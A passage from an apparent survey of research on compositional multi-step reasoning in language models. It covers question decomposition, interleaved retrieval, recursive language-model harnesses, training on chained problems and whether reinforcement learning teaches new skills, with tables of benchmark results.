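Splitting a question into parts produces large gains when the splitting is mechanical, but only small ones otherwise. On SCAN, the least-to-most prompt also included eight examples of how to split a command, which the chain-of-thought prompt lacked. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the model could solve almost all of those it had failed when a person split them into parts, so finding the parts was harder for it than solving them. Examples of splitting also don't carry over well to other kinds of question. A prompt that shows how to split maths problems doesn't help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

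### Searching again after each answer

Splitting matters more when a model has to look facts up, because it may not know what to search for until it has the first answer. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, who also built MuSiQue, give the example of a roller coaster called Lost Gravity and the country where it was manufactured. Their method alternates between searching and reasoning:

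1. A search program looks up the question and finds a page on Lost Gravity, which doesn't say where it was made.
2. The model reads the page and writes that Mack Rides manufactured Lost Gravity.
3. That sentence becomes the next search query, which finds text about Mack Rides.
4. The model writes the next sentence, and the rounds continue until it states an answer or reaches eight steps.

The model then writes a new answer using everything the searches found. With GPT-3, these searches found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search did. The answers' F1 score rose by 7.1 points on HotpotQA and MuSiQue and by 13.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On a fourth benchmark, the searches found 21 points more of the necessary paragraphs but the answers didn't improve, probably because GPT-3 had already learned the facts in training.

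Self-ask can use a search engine too. With one, it gave exactly the right answer to 40.1% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 15.2% of MuSiQue's two-hop questions, compared with 57.7% and 34.2% for Trivedi and colleagues' method. The comparison is rough because the two methods used different models and search tools.

A wrong first hop can make every later hop wrong. One MuSiQue question is about the castle in the city where the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. The correct chain goes from Jane Siberry to Toronto to Casa Loma. Without any search, GPT-3 gave the band The The as the performer, then London as the city and the Tower of London as the castle. If the same mistake happened between two searches, the next query would be about The The, and the search would return accurate pages about the wrong performer, with nothing in them to reveal the error.

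Searching at every step makes such mistakes rarer. Trivedi and colleagues checked 40 chains of thought from each benchmark by hand and found factual errors 50% less common on HotpotQA, and 40% less common on 2WikiMultihopQA, than with a single search. But the ChemComp results with perfect retrieval showed that good search isn't enough by itself.

### Showing the skills separately

In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that putting examples of each of two skills in the prompt usually makes a model worse at combining them.

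The researchers tested 12 models with public weights on nine tasks that combined simpler skills, using symbols the models had to learn from the prompt. In one task, an asterisk before two words means each should be replaced with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means they should be swapped, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". Given "* Rich Humble #", the model should do both and answer "Proud Poor". The prompt mixed examples of each skill alone with a few examples of the combination, in random order.

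More examples of the combination helped, but more examples of the separate skills hurt most models. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per skill rose from 2 to 30. The models often performed just one of the skills, and did so more often when they had seen more examples of it. They seemed to treat every example as a possible template for the whole answer, even those that showed only one step.

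Writing out the intermediate result did not reliably fix this. Given "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly replaced each word with its opposite in the first step, writing "Shrink Disrespect #". It then only had to swap the words. It swapped them correctly but also reversed their meanings again, ending with "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues then labelled the steps. An example of finding opposites now filled in steps 1 and 2 and had question marks at step 3, while an example of swapping had question marks at step 1. These are average accuracies for three of the larger models, with 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination:

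| Model | Answers only | Chain of thought | Labelled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8% | 77.6% | 87.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Labelled steps gave the best result for 10 of the 12 models, which supports the idea that the models had trouble matching skills to steps. However, the labels also give the model the breakdown of the task. The problem may fade as models improve, since Llama 3.3 did just as well with an ordinary chain of thought, and the researchers did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.

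### A program that calls the model

A prompt can only suggest how a model should split a task. A program can carry out the split, by sending each part to the model separately and joining the answers. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model writes that program itself:

1. The system stores the user's text as a variable in Python, a programming language. The model sees only a short description, such as the text's length and opening words.
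2. The model writes code to inspect the text and cut it into pieces.
3. The code calls a language model on the pieces, often in a loop, and stores the replies in other variables.
4. The model sees a shortened printout, writes more code if necessary, and finally marks one variable as the answer.

The researchers used GPT-5 to write the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to answer the calls. Each multi-hop question in BrowseComp-Plus comes with 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and then combining the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

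| System | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 44% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summaries of the text | 70.5% | 46% | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in a file | 94% | 52% | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, code but no calls | 88% | 36% | 43.9 |
| Recursive model with calls | 91.3% | 56% | 58.0 |

The last column gives F1 scores. GPT-5's zero on BrowseComp-Plus doesn't measure composition, because the documents run to at least 6 million tokens and don't fit in its context window. A system that could search them with code did well on multi-hop questions even without calling the model on parts of the text. The calls mattered more on the two OOLONG tests, where code can count and compare entries but can't easily determine what each one means. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, but the difference is very large.

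Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study this design further. A harness is the program around a model that controls what it sees and which tools it can use. They argue that a good harness turns an unfamiliar long task into short calls of a familiar kind, so the model never has to handle the whole task at once. These are average scores on eight long-text benchmarks, with the models' weights unchanged:

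| Harness | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Pi, a coding agent that can call helper agents | 19.0 | 34.9 |
| Python without calls to the model | 16.1 | 36.5 |
| Recursive language model | 15.3 | 46.1 |

The recursive harness helped the newer model but hurt the older one, which in many runs reached the 40-turn limit or made a huge number of calls. Some of the newer model's gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where it again scored zero without a harness. On the other seven benchmarks, its average rose from 34.8 to 43.4.

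The researchers then trained the newer model to use the harness, which raised its average to 58.5. To test whether this trained model, RLM-27B, could combine whole tasks, they picked 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four. The model had to solve each task to receive the next, with two attempts at each. If the tasks were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. It was working through all four tasks in one growing record. After further training to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. A model using a harness can therefore still fail to combine tasks it can solve separately, and starting each task with a clean record removes much of the problem.

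### Who chooses the split

A sceptic could object that these systems don't teach a model to compose, because a person designs the composition and the model only fills in the parts. This is largely true of the 2022 methods, whose demonstrations show the model how to split a question. Some recent prompts prescribe the split even more strictly. One prompt in *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (2026) instructs the model to ask for the missing link first, and another requires exactly two sub-questions for a comparison.

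In a recursive language model, a person designs the tools and writes general advice, but the model chooses where to split the text and writes the questions about each piece. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a version without Python, in which the model writes a marker to open a sub-problem, pauses, and resumes when the answer returns.

Models don't always choose well. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems whose parts depend on one another:

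| System | Overall | Maths | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7% | 26.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| Recursive model | 50.6% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Recursive model, with hints on how to split | 65.6% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

When the model decided for itself how to split the questions, it did far better on logic and chess but much worse on maths and computer science. Hints from the researchers more than made up for those losses. The objection therefore partly applies here too, since over half of the total gain depended on human advice.

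The best evidence against it comes from Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, who used reinforcement learning to train a recursive system on short tasks, without worked examples of how to split them. On OOLONG lists eight times as long as those in training, the system's score rose from 32% to 60%, while the same model trained without a harness stayed at 32%. Through training, the model learned when and how to use the harness to split tasks.

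The 58.5 average of RLM-27B is weaker evidence because a different model chose how to split the questions. Claude Opus 5.5 used separate examples from each benchmark to propose a program for solving them, and RLM-27B learned from solutions that followed those programs. Advice alone can also reduce performance. When the researchers only suggested that RLM-27B hand over the remaining tasks in a chain, the share of chains it completed fell from 55.2% to 47.2%.

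### What the extra calls cost

Least-to-most prompting normally uses one model call to split the question and another to answer each part, though on GSM8K a single call did all of this. Trivedi and colleagues' method, which alternates searches with reasoning, makes a call for every sentence of reasoning. For a question like the one about Yoko Ono, where the model knows both facts, an ordinary chain of thought in a single call is usually enough.

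Recursive systems cost more on average, and their cost is harder to predict. With GPT-5, using one raised the average cost of an OOLONG question from $0.14 to $0.43, and of an OOLONG-Pairs question from $0.16 to $0.33. The typical run was cheaper than asking GPT-5 directly, but a few runs in which the system had difficulty finding an answer raised the average.

The averages per task on the eight long-text benchmarks show how much depends on the model in charge. Tokens here include everything that the main model and its calls read or wrote:

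| Model in the recursive harness | Turns | Calls | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.9 | 697 | 1,535,000 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.4 | 87 | 721,000 | 46.1 |
| RLM-27B | 6.5 | 99 | 385,000 | 58.5 |

The weakest model made the most calls but benefited least from them. RLM-27B made slightly more calls than the model it was built from but used about half as many tokens, because it took far fewer turns.

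Models can also make too many calls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to warn Qwen3-Coder, a large programming model, against this because it would otherwise make thousands of calls for basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated their experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant calls, long delays and sharply higher token use.

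## Building multi-step training problems from simple ones

Splitting a question at run time mostly leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning could make the model itself better at long chains of steps, but it needs many multi-step problems whose answers a program can check, and these are slow and expensive to write. Short problems with known answers are plentiful, so several research groups join them into multi-step ones, which still have a checkable answer and need no new labels.

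Motwani and colleagues describe two ways to make one problem depend on another. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 18. In the second problem, Ella earned $30 for 3 hours of dog walking, and the solver must find how much she would earn for 12 hours.

- **Substitution** puts the first answer into the second problem and recalculates the result. Ella now earned $18, so the answer changes from $120 to $72.
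- **A fixed template** keeps the original number but describes it through the first answer. Ella earned "12 dollars more than the first answer", which is still $30, so the answer is still $120.

The fixed template is easier to apply, because it needs no way of working out a new answer.

### Chains that grow during training

Motwani and colleagues' own method, h1, uses substitution on the school maths problems in GSM8K. It works like this:

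1. A program picks several problems that the model can often solve separately.
2. A simple conversion, called an adapter, turns each answer into a number for the next problem. It may leave the answer unchanged, multiply it or change its units.
3. The prompt lists the problems in order, and the program keeps only the last answer for checking.
4. The model makes 16 attempts at each chain, and only the final answer earns a reward.
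5. Training begins with single problems, moves on to chains of two, and continues up to chains of five. Each stage has 200 training steps and only 200 problems.

One chain of five problems, each using the answer to the one before, shows what the untrained model gets wrong. Janet earns $18 a day from selling eggs. Ella earned that amount for 3 hours of dog walking, so she would earn $72 for 12 hours. Peter buys 72 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each, and pays $20. Fred makes 20 gallons of root beer, loses 16 of them, and shares the rest among four people, who get 1 gallon each. Craig has $40, spends $12 on squirt guns and $3 on one pack of water balloons, and has $25 left.

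The untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was correct up to Peter's $20. It then divided 20 by 4 without justification and got 5 gallons for Fred instead of 20. After several more mistakes, it concluded that Craig had −$20. The trained model copied each answer into the next problem before solving it, and reached $25.

Motwani and colleagues compared the growing chains with three other ways of spending the same amount of computation:

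| Training | One problem | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.79% | 35.06% | 20.07% | 6.70% | 3.57% |
| Single problems only | 86.80% | 37.14% | 21.43% | 6.70% | 3.87% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.80% | 12.66% | 2.04% | 0.54% | 0.00% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.71% | 43.36% | 20.41% | 3.22% | 1.49% |
| One problem, then two, up to five | 85.97% | 58.51% | 36.39% | 18.77% | 9.82% |

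Only the growing chains helped at every length. The model also solved 2 to 4% of chains of six to eight problems, which were longer than any it had trained on and which the untrained model almost never solved. It still failed on nine out of ten five-problem chains.

Training on single problems again did little to improve performance on chains. Training only on five-problem chains often leaves nothing to reinforce, because the untrained model rarely solves them. If all the chains were equally hard, more than half of the groups of 16 attempts would contain no success.

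The benefits extended beyond chained school problems. These are some of the results on other tests, with ordinary reinforcement learning on single GSM8K problems for comparison:

| Test | Untrained | Single problems | Growing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition maths | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| GSM-Symbolic P2, harder school maths | 43.1% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
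| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Hash-hop, following links between random strings | 16.0% | 14.8% | 18.7% |

The AIME score doubled, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the model went from solving about 1.5 of them on average to about 3. The model trained on single problems also seems to have gone through only the first of the five training stages, in which case part of the difference comes from the amount of training. Scores fell slightly on geometry and on a test of simulating a grid of cells.

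The method also improved two other models, though the larger one gained less. Llama 3.2 3B's score on pairs rose from 11.8% to 35.3%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on chains of harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Its average score on chains of one to four problems rose from 45.5% to 50.7%, but ordinary training on single problems had already raised it to 47.8%.

### How much data a curriculum saves

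Motwani and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for starting with short chains. When a program checks only the final answer, the useful signal in a batch of N attempts is proportional to N × s, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds half as often therefore needs twice as many attempts for an equally reliable update.

If the model gets each of H steps right with probability q, its probability of solving the full chain is s = qᴴ. When training directly on the full chain, the number of attempts needed per update therefore grows exponentially with H, as 1/qᴴ.

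Now suppose that training lengthens the chain only after the model has nearly mastered every earlier step. For the model to complete all H steps with probability c, its error rate on each step can be at most ε, where (1 − ε)ᴴ = c. The number of attempts needed per update grows like 1/ε, so it is roughly proportional to H. According to the same analysis, this schedule is as efficient as having a checker mark every step.

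For a chain of 20 steps with q = 0.5, the first quantity is 2²⁰, or about a million. With a target of c = 0.5, the error rate ε can be at most 3.4%, so the second quantity is about 29. These figures leave out constant factors, and the curriculum has 20 stages instead of one, but the difference is still very large.

The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that each position in the chain has its own skill, stored in its own weights, and that practice on shorter chains can't improve that skill. It also assumes that the model never forgets earlier steps and moves on only when it has almost mastered the current one. The experiment did not meet this last condition, since the model moved on from pairs when it was solving 56% of them.

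The published scores allow a rough check of the first assumption. Dividing accuracy on three-problem chains by accuracy on pairs estimates how often the model gets the third problem right after getting the first two right. This rate was 57% before training, 51% after training on pairs and 67% after training on triples, as the theory predicts. But the corresponding rate for the fourth problem rose from 33% to 42% after training on pairs alone, which the theory rules out. The numbers are noisy, but the skills are probably not as separate as the proof requires.

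The theory also doesn't explain the worst result in the experiment, the drop in accuracy on pairs from 35% to 13%. It predicts that mixing all lengths should take about H times as long as a curriculum, which wouldn't cause such a drop, so something else must have gone wrong in that run.

Long problems are much scarcer than short ones in many fields, so Motwani and colleagues also tried training with fewer four-problem chains (25 instead of 100) and more of the shorter ones. Accuracy on four-problem chains was nearly as high, at 15.5% compared with 16.6%, but training used about a third more tokens.

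### Making solved problems useful again

Reinforcement learning also stalls on problems that are too easy. The usual method, called GRPO, makes a group of attempts at the same problem and gives each one a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gets 6 of 8 attempts right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 8 attempts are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

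This happens more often as a model improves. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 problems from MATH. Within 50 training steps, it was solving more than half of the problems on every attempt. That share later settled at about 75%, leaving only about 3,000 problems from which the model could still learn.

Joining two easy problems can produce one that the model sometimes fails. A model that solves each problem 95% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all 8 attempts right on a single problem. If errors are independent, it solves a joined pair at most about 90% of the time, so its chance of getting all 8 attempts right falls to at most about 44%. Xu and colleagues found a larger drop when they joined problems from a set of 200. The share that one small model always solved fell from 81.5% to 41.4%.

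Their method uses a fixed template:

1. The first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7, so the composed problem calls this sum X.
2. The second problem asks the reader to simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p·4) + (4 − 1÷3)(6p − 9). The method replaces the first 1 with Y.
3. Since X = 7 and Y has to equal 1, the composed problem adds the sentence "Y is 6 less than X."
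4. The answer is still that of the second problem, 16p − 31, so the existing answer can check it.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes the changes and checks each step. To make a chain of three problems, the method joins another problem to the front of a pair. Xu and colleagues paired each of the 12,000 problems with 20 randomly chosen first problems, and about 199,000 pairs passed the checks. Earlier work with the same checks found errors in fewer than 2% of the problems that passed.

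They then trained four models for the same number of updates on either the original problems or the pairs. These are average scores on six benchmarks, four in maths and two that cover many subjects:

| Model | Original problems | 12,000 pairs | 199,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

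Most of the gain came from joining the problems, since 12,000 pairs did nearly as well as 199,000. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but the trend is modest up to 14 billion parameters, and the jump at 30 billion may be due more to a poor baseline than to size. The 30-billion model uses only part of its network for each token, and after training on the original problems it scored eight points below the 14-billion model.

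Several controls on the 4-billion-parameter model suggest that the dependence between the problems matters, since the gain appeared only when the model had to work out X. When the prompt contained the same two problems without a link, the average was 24.8, worse than training on single problems. When the prompt linked them but also gave the value of X, the average was 28.0, about the same as for single problems.

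Another test used only the 7,200 problems that a partly trained model always solved. Further training on these problems raised the model's score only from 22.2 to 22.6, even when the researchers allowed up to 32 attempts at each one to find a mistake. Training on pairs made from the same problems raised the score to 24.9.

As in h1, a curriculum worked best. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.4 after training on single problems until progress stopped, then on pairs. A third stage with chains of three raised the average to 36.4. Some of the gain may come from the longer training. Training on chains of three from the start was no better than training on pairs from the start (29.8 compared with 30.3), so longer chains are not useful in themselves.

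### What the final answer teaches about the steps

Checking only the final answer could reward a solution whose intermediate steps are wrong. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) studies this theoretically, treating a solution as a series of choices among a fixed set of simple tasks. It derives how training changes the model's choices at each step on average, and finds that the direction of the change depends on how much each choice improves the chance of a correct final answer. Rewarding the final answer therefore teaches the right steps for some problems but can fail to for others.

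Linked problems seem to be a favourable case, because a wrong X normally leads to a wrong answer. Only 0.43% of the attempts that Xu and colleagues examined reached the right final answer with the wrong X. The model also found X more reliably as training went on, though it was not rewarded directly for doing so.

Xu and colleagues examined 40 pairs that a model failed although it could solve both problems separately, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures. The model went wrong at the link in 22 cases, in the first problem in 7, and in the second in 11. The model trained on pairs failed only 13 of the 40, 7 of them at the link. Some of this improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose pairs that the original model had failed, and it might have solved some of them on another try.

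The two problems can also come from different subjects. In one pair, the first problem asks for the mass of an object that a force of 50 newtons accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. The answer in kilograms, 25, becomes X, and the second problem, about complex numbers, uses a number "23 less than X". Training the 4-billion-parameter model on pairs like this gave an average score of 32.6, compared with 26.8 for mixing separate physics and maths problems and 29.5 for training on maths first and physics afterwards. But pairs made only of maths problems reached 31.4, so most of the advantage comes from joining problems rather than from crossing subjects.

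### Splitting, choosing and verifying

The links in these chains are artificial. In the chain about Janet and Craig, the prompt includes an instruction to substitute the answer from one step for a letter in the next. Few real problems come with such instructions. The model practises carrying results forward but gets little practice at finding the parts of a problem for itself.

Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *HERMES*, join problems in more varied ways and hide the joins better. They train a model to give parts of its work to fresh copies of itself, much as recursive language models do, and they wanted problems that call for different ways of dividing the work. They use five types:

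| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Add the answers to two or three independent problems | 342 + 7 + 2,000 = 2,349 |
| Chaining | The first answer decides which of three other problems to solve, and the two answers are added | 342 is divisible by 3, which selects the first problem; 342 + 7 = 349 |
| Verifying | Add someone's claimed answer to the true one | Priya claims 4,208 but the true answer is 113; 4,208 + 113 = 4,321 |
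| Several attempts | Reword a problem of medium difficulty | Answer unchanged |
| One attempt | Reword an easy problem | Answer unchanged |

For the first three types, the final answer is the remainder after dividing the total by 1,000, so the examples give 349, 349 and 321. In the verifying problems, each original problem appears once with a correct claim and once with a wrong one, so a model can't succeed by always accepting or always rejecting the claim.

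Only chaining makes one part depend on another, and there the first answer selects the next question instead of supplying a number for it.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrites each composed problem to sound natural, with instructions not to label the parts or hint at how to solve them. It then tries to solve the original and the rewritten version five times each. The researchers discard the rewritten version if it is much harder to solve, since the rewriting may have changed its meaning. Of 1,141 problems, 708 passed this check, and the researchers added 500 of these to 5,239 ordinary problems in the training set.

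On 238 contest problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 37.1% when it answered directly, but only 16.2% when it could delegate work to helpers, because it delegated badly. In the full training programme, learning from stronger models' solutions raised its score with helpers to 39.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 47.3%.

The composed problems contributed little or nothing to that gain. Reinforcement learning without them reached 46.3%, and scores varied by one or two points between repeated runs. Adding 500 reworded ordinary problems instead gave 45.6%. Without a curriculum that gradually gave the model more freedom to delegate work, the composed problems brought no benefit, with scores of 45.3% with them and 46.1% without. They made up less than a tenth of the training set, so this was not a strong test. *HERMES* offers more varied ways to join problems, but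 not yet good evidence that the variety helps.

### Learning from fictional worlds

The composed problems so far are mathematical, and most of them combine skills. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, asked whether similar training helps with questions that combine facts. Instead of joining existing problems, they generated new ones from rules, using four programs:

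- PhantomWiki, which asks about invented people and their relatives, friends, jobs and hobbies
- GSM-∞, which turns graphs of quantities into arithmetic problems
- a generator of family trees, which asks how two people are related
- a generator of logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth

Each program supplied 10,000 training problems. The PhantomWiki questions needed one to nine hops, and the prompt contained the articles on all 25 people in that world. Since many of these questions had several correct answers, the reward was the F1 score, which gives partial credit. Problems from the other three programs had a simple reward for the right answer.

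After this training, the researchers tested the models on 500 questions from each of five multi-hop benchmarks. Three were HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The fourth used questions rewritten so that memorised Wikipedia facts would not help, and the fifth had questions of up to six hops.

Training on PhantomWiki raised the F1 of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131%, depending on the benchmark. These are relative gains from low starting points. A 56% gain on its HotpotQA score of 36 out of 100 gives 56, slightly below the 59 that Qwen3-1.7B gets without this training. However, the training data contained no fact that could help with the real questions, so the model must have learned something more general. Training on arithmetic and logic puzzles also helped.

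The models might have improved only by learning the answer format that the scoring program expects. To check this, Kabra and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for format alone. On HotpotQA, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 2 to 43, so format accounted for much of that model's improvement. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose only from 36 to 38.

Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the improvement in the Qwen3 models came from learning to combine facts. That is convincing for the smallest model but less so for Qwen3-1.7B, which went from 59 to 64 with the format reward and to 67 after training on GSM-∞. The benchmark scores have a standard error of about 2 points, so most of that gain could have come from the format.

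They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions that GSM-∞ provides:

| Model | Training on GSM-∞ | GSM-∞ accuracy | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 2.4% | 36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 13.5% | 59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 58 |
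| Qwen3-1.7B | Reinforcement learning | 85.3% | 67 |

Fine-tuning improved the smaller model more than reinforcement learning did on GSM-∞, but much less on HotpotQA. This may be partly because the solutions used for fine-tuning are strings of definitions, such as "Define adult wolf in Maple Creek as r; so r = 2", and learning to write this way may not help a model answer questions about Wikipedia articles. Solutions in ordinary prose might have helped more on HotpotQA, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning in general fails to teach composition.

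The models' written reasoning improved along with their answers. MuSiQue provides the correct answer to each hop, and these intermediate answers appeared more often in the models' reasoning as training went on. The models also got better at PhantomWiki and GSM-∞ problems longer than any they had trained on.

All five benchmarks supplied the necessary facts in the prompt, and the models could write out their reasoning. The results therefore don't show that such training helps a model to combine facts stored in its weights, or to answer without written steps, where the failures are much more severe.

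Results were mixed for the two larger models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already did well before training. Limited memory forced the researchers to reduce the attempts per question from 16 to 8 for the first model and 4 for the second, which may have weakened the training. The method may also be less useful for a model that has already learned to combine facts from a prompt.

With the same number of examples, training on real questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue still gave the best results on that same benchmark, ahead of training on generated questions. But a program can produce any number of generated questions at almost no cost, and Qwen3-0.6B was still improving when it reached the end of its 10,000 generated examples.

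## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new combinations

Motwani et al. and Xu et al. raised models' scores by training them on linked problems, but higher scores don't show that the models learned to do something new. The models may already have been able to produce the right solutions, though rarely, and reinforcement learning may only have made them do so more often. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do, developers who want the model to combine skills in new ways must teach those combinations earlier, in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning.

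### Counting successes over many attempts

Much of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,024 of 64%. Comparing a model before and after RL at a large k should therefore show whether training enabled it to solve new problems or only made it succeed more often on problems it could already solve.

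In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The models with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but those without it caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

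Suppose, for example, that before reinforcement learning a model solves each of 100 problems in 10% of its attempts, and that afterwards it always solves 70 of them and never solves the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 70% of the problems and the original model solves about 10%. With a hundred attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 70%, but the original model solves nearly all of them.

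Lucky guesses explain little of the result. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. Before RL, the model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained correct reasoning. They concluded that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, and can stop it from finding others. By contrast, training models to imitate a stronger model's solutions did let them solve problems they could not solve before.

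A low pass@k doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since with enough attempts even random tokens would produce the answer. If 1,024 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it may not be zero. The results also depend on which problems are tested. Pretraining includes a lot of maths and code, so models may already know how to combine the skills that maths and code benchmarks need, leaving RL little to add.

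### Invented functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a test that pretraining could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One of them, func_16, removes repeated neighbouring letters, so it turns "tihess" into "tihes". They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages:

1. The model saw a function's definition and reasoned in writing about what the function would do to a string. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function did.
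2. The researchers split the functions into two sets. With the definitions hidden, the model practised on one set by RL, which rewarded only correct final answers. The tests used the other set.

In the second stage, some models were trained with RL on single functions and others on pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). After RL on single functions, a model applied one function correctly about 90% of the time, but solved fewer than 25% of the pairs and almost no longer chains. RL on pairs raised accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although training never included chains that long.

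Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model attempts problems and then learns to imitate its own correct solutions, did not have this effect. Several rounds of it on the same kind of pairs improved accuracy on three functions by less than 1%.

RL on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. After imitation training or RL on single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by analysing only one function, and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After RL on pairs, none ignored the composition, and the most common error was applying a single function wrongly.

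The benefit carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 − 14 + 18 = 99). A model first learned the basic skills of Countdown by imitation, then received RL only on the string functions. On three-number puzzles it scored about 17% before RL, 20% after RL on single functions and 35% after RL that included pairs of functions. A model that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

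This transfer is hard to interpret. Countdown mostly requires searching for the right operations, whereas the string problems state which functions to apply and in what order. RL on pairs may have taught the model to keep working until it reached a final answer, which would help with both tasks.

Yuan and colleagues also measured pass@k. The trained model's lead shrank with more attempts on single functions and pairs, as in the earlier study, but grew on longer chains. With five functions, it rose from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. They see this as clear evidence of a new skill, and suspect that earlier researchers missed such gains because they tested models on problems the models could already solve.

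A lead that widens with more attempts is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems, because it can appear even when both models can solve the problem. For example, a trained model with a 4% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts, and an untrained model with a 0.1% chance would do so 64% of the time. The trained model's lead would grow from about 4 percentage points to 36. Still, RL made very rare successes fairly common on combinations of functions that the model had not practised.

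### Building shortcuts from single steps

Llama 3.1 had also seen plenty of code in pretraining, where nested function calls are common, so RL may have revived a general tendency to compose functions instead of creating one. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raise this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoid the problem by training a small transformer from scratch. They also presented this work at an ICML 2026 workshop as *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*.

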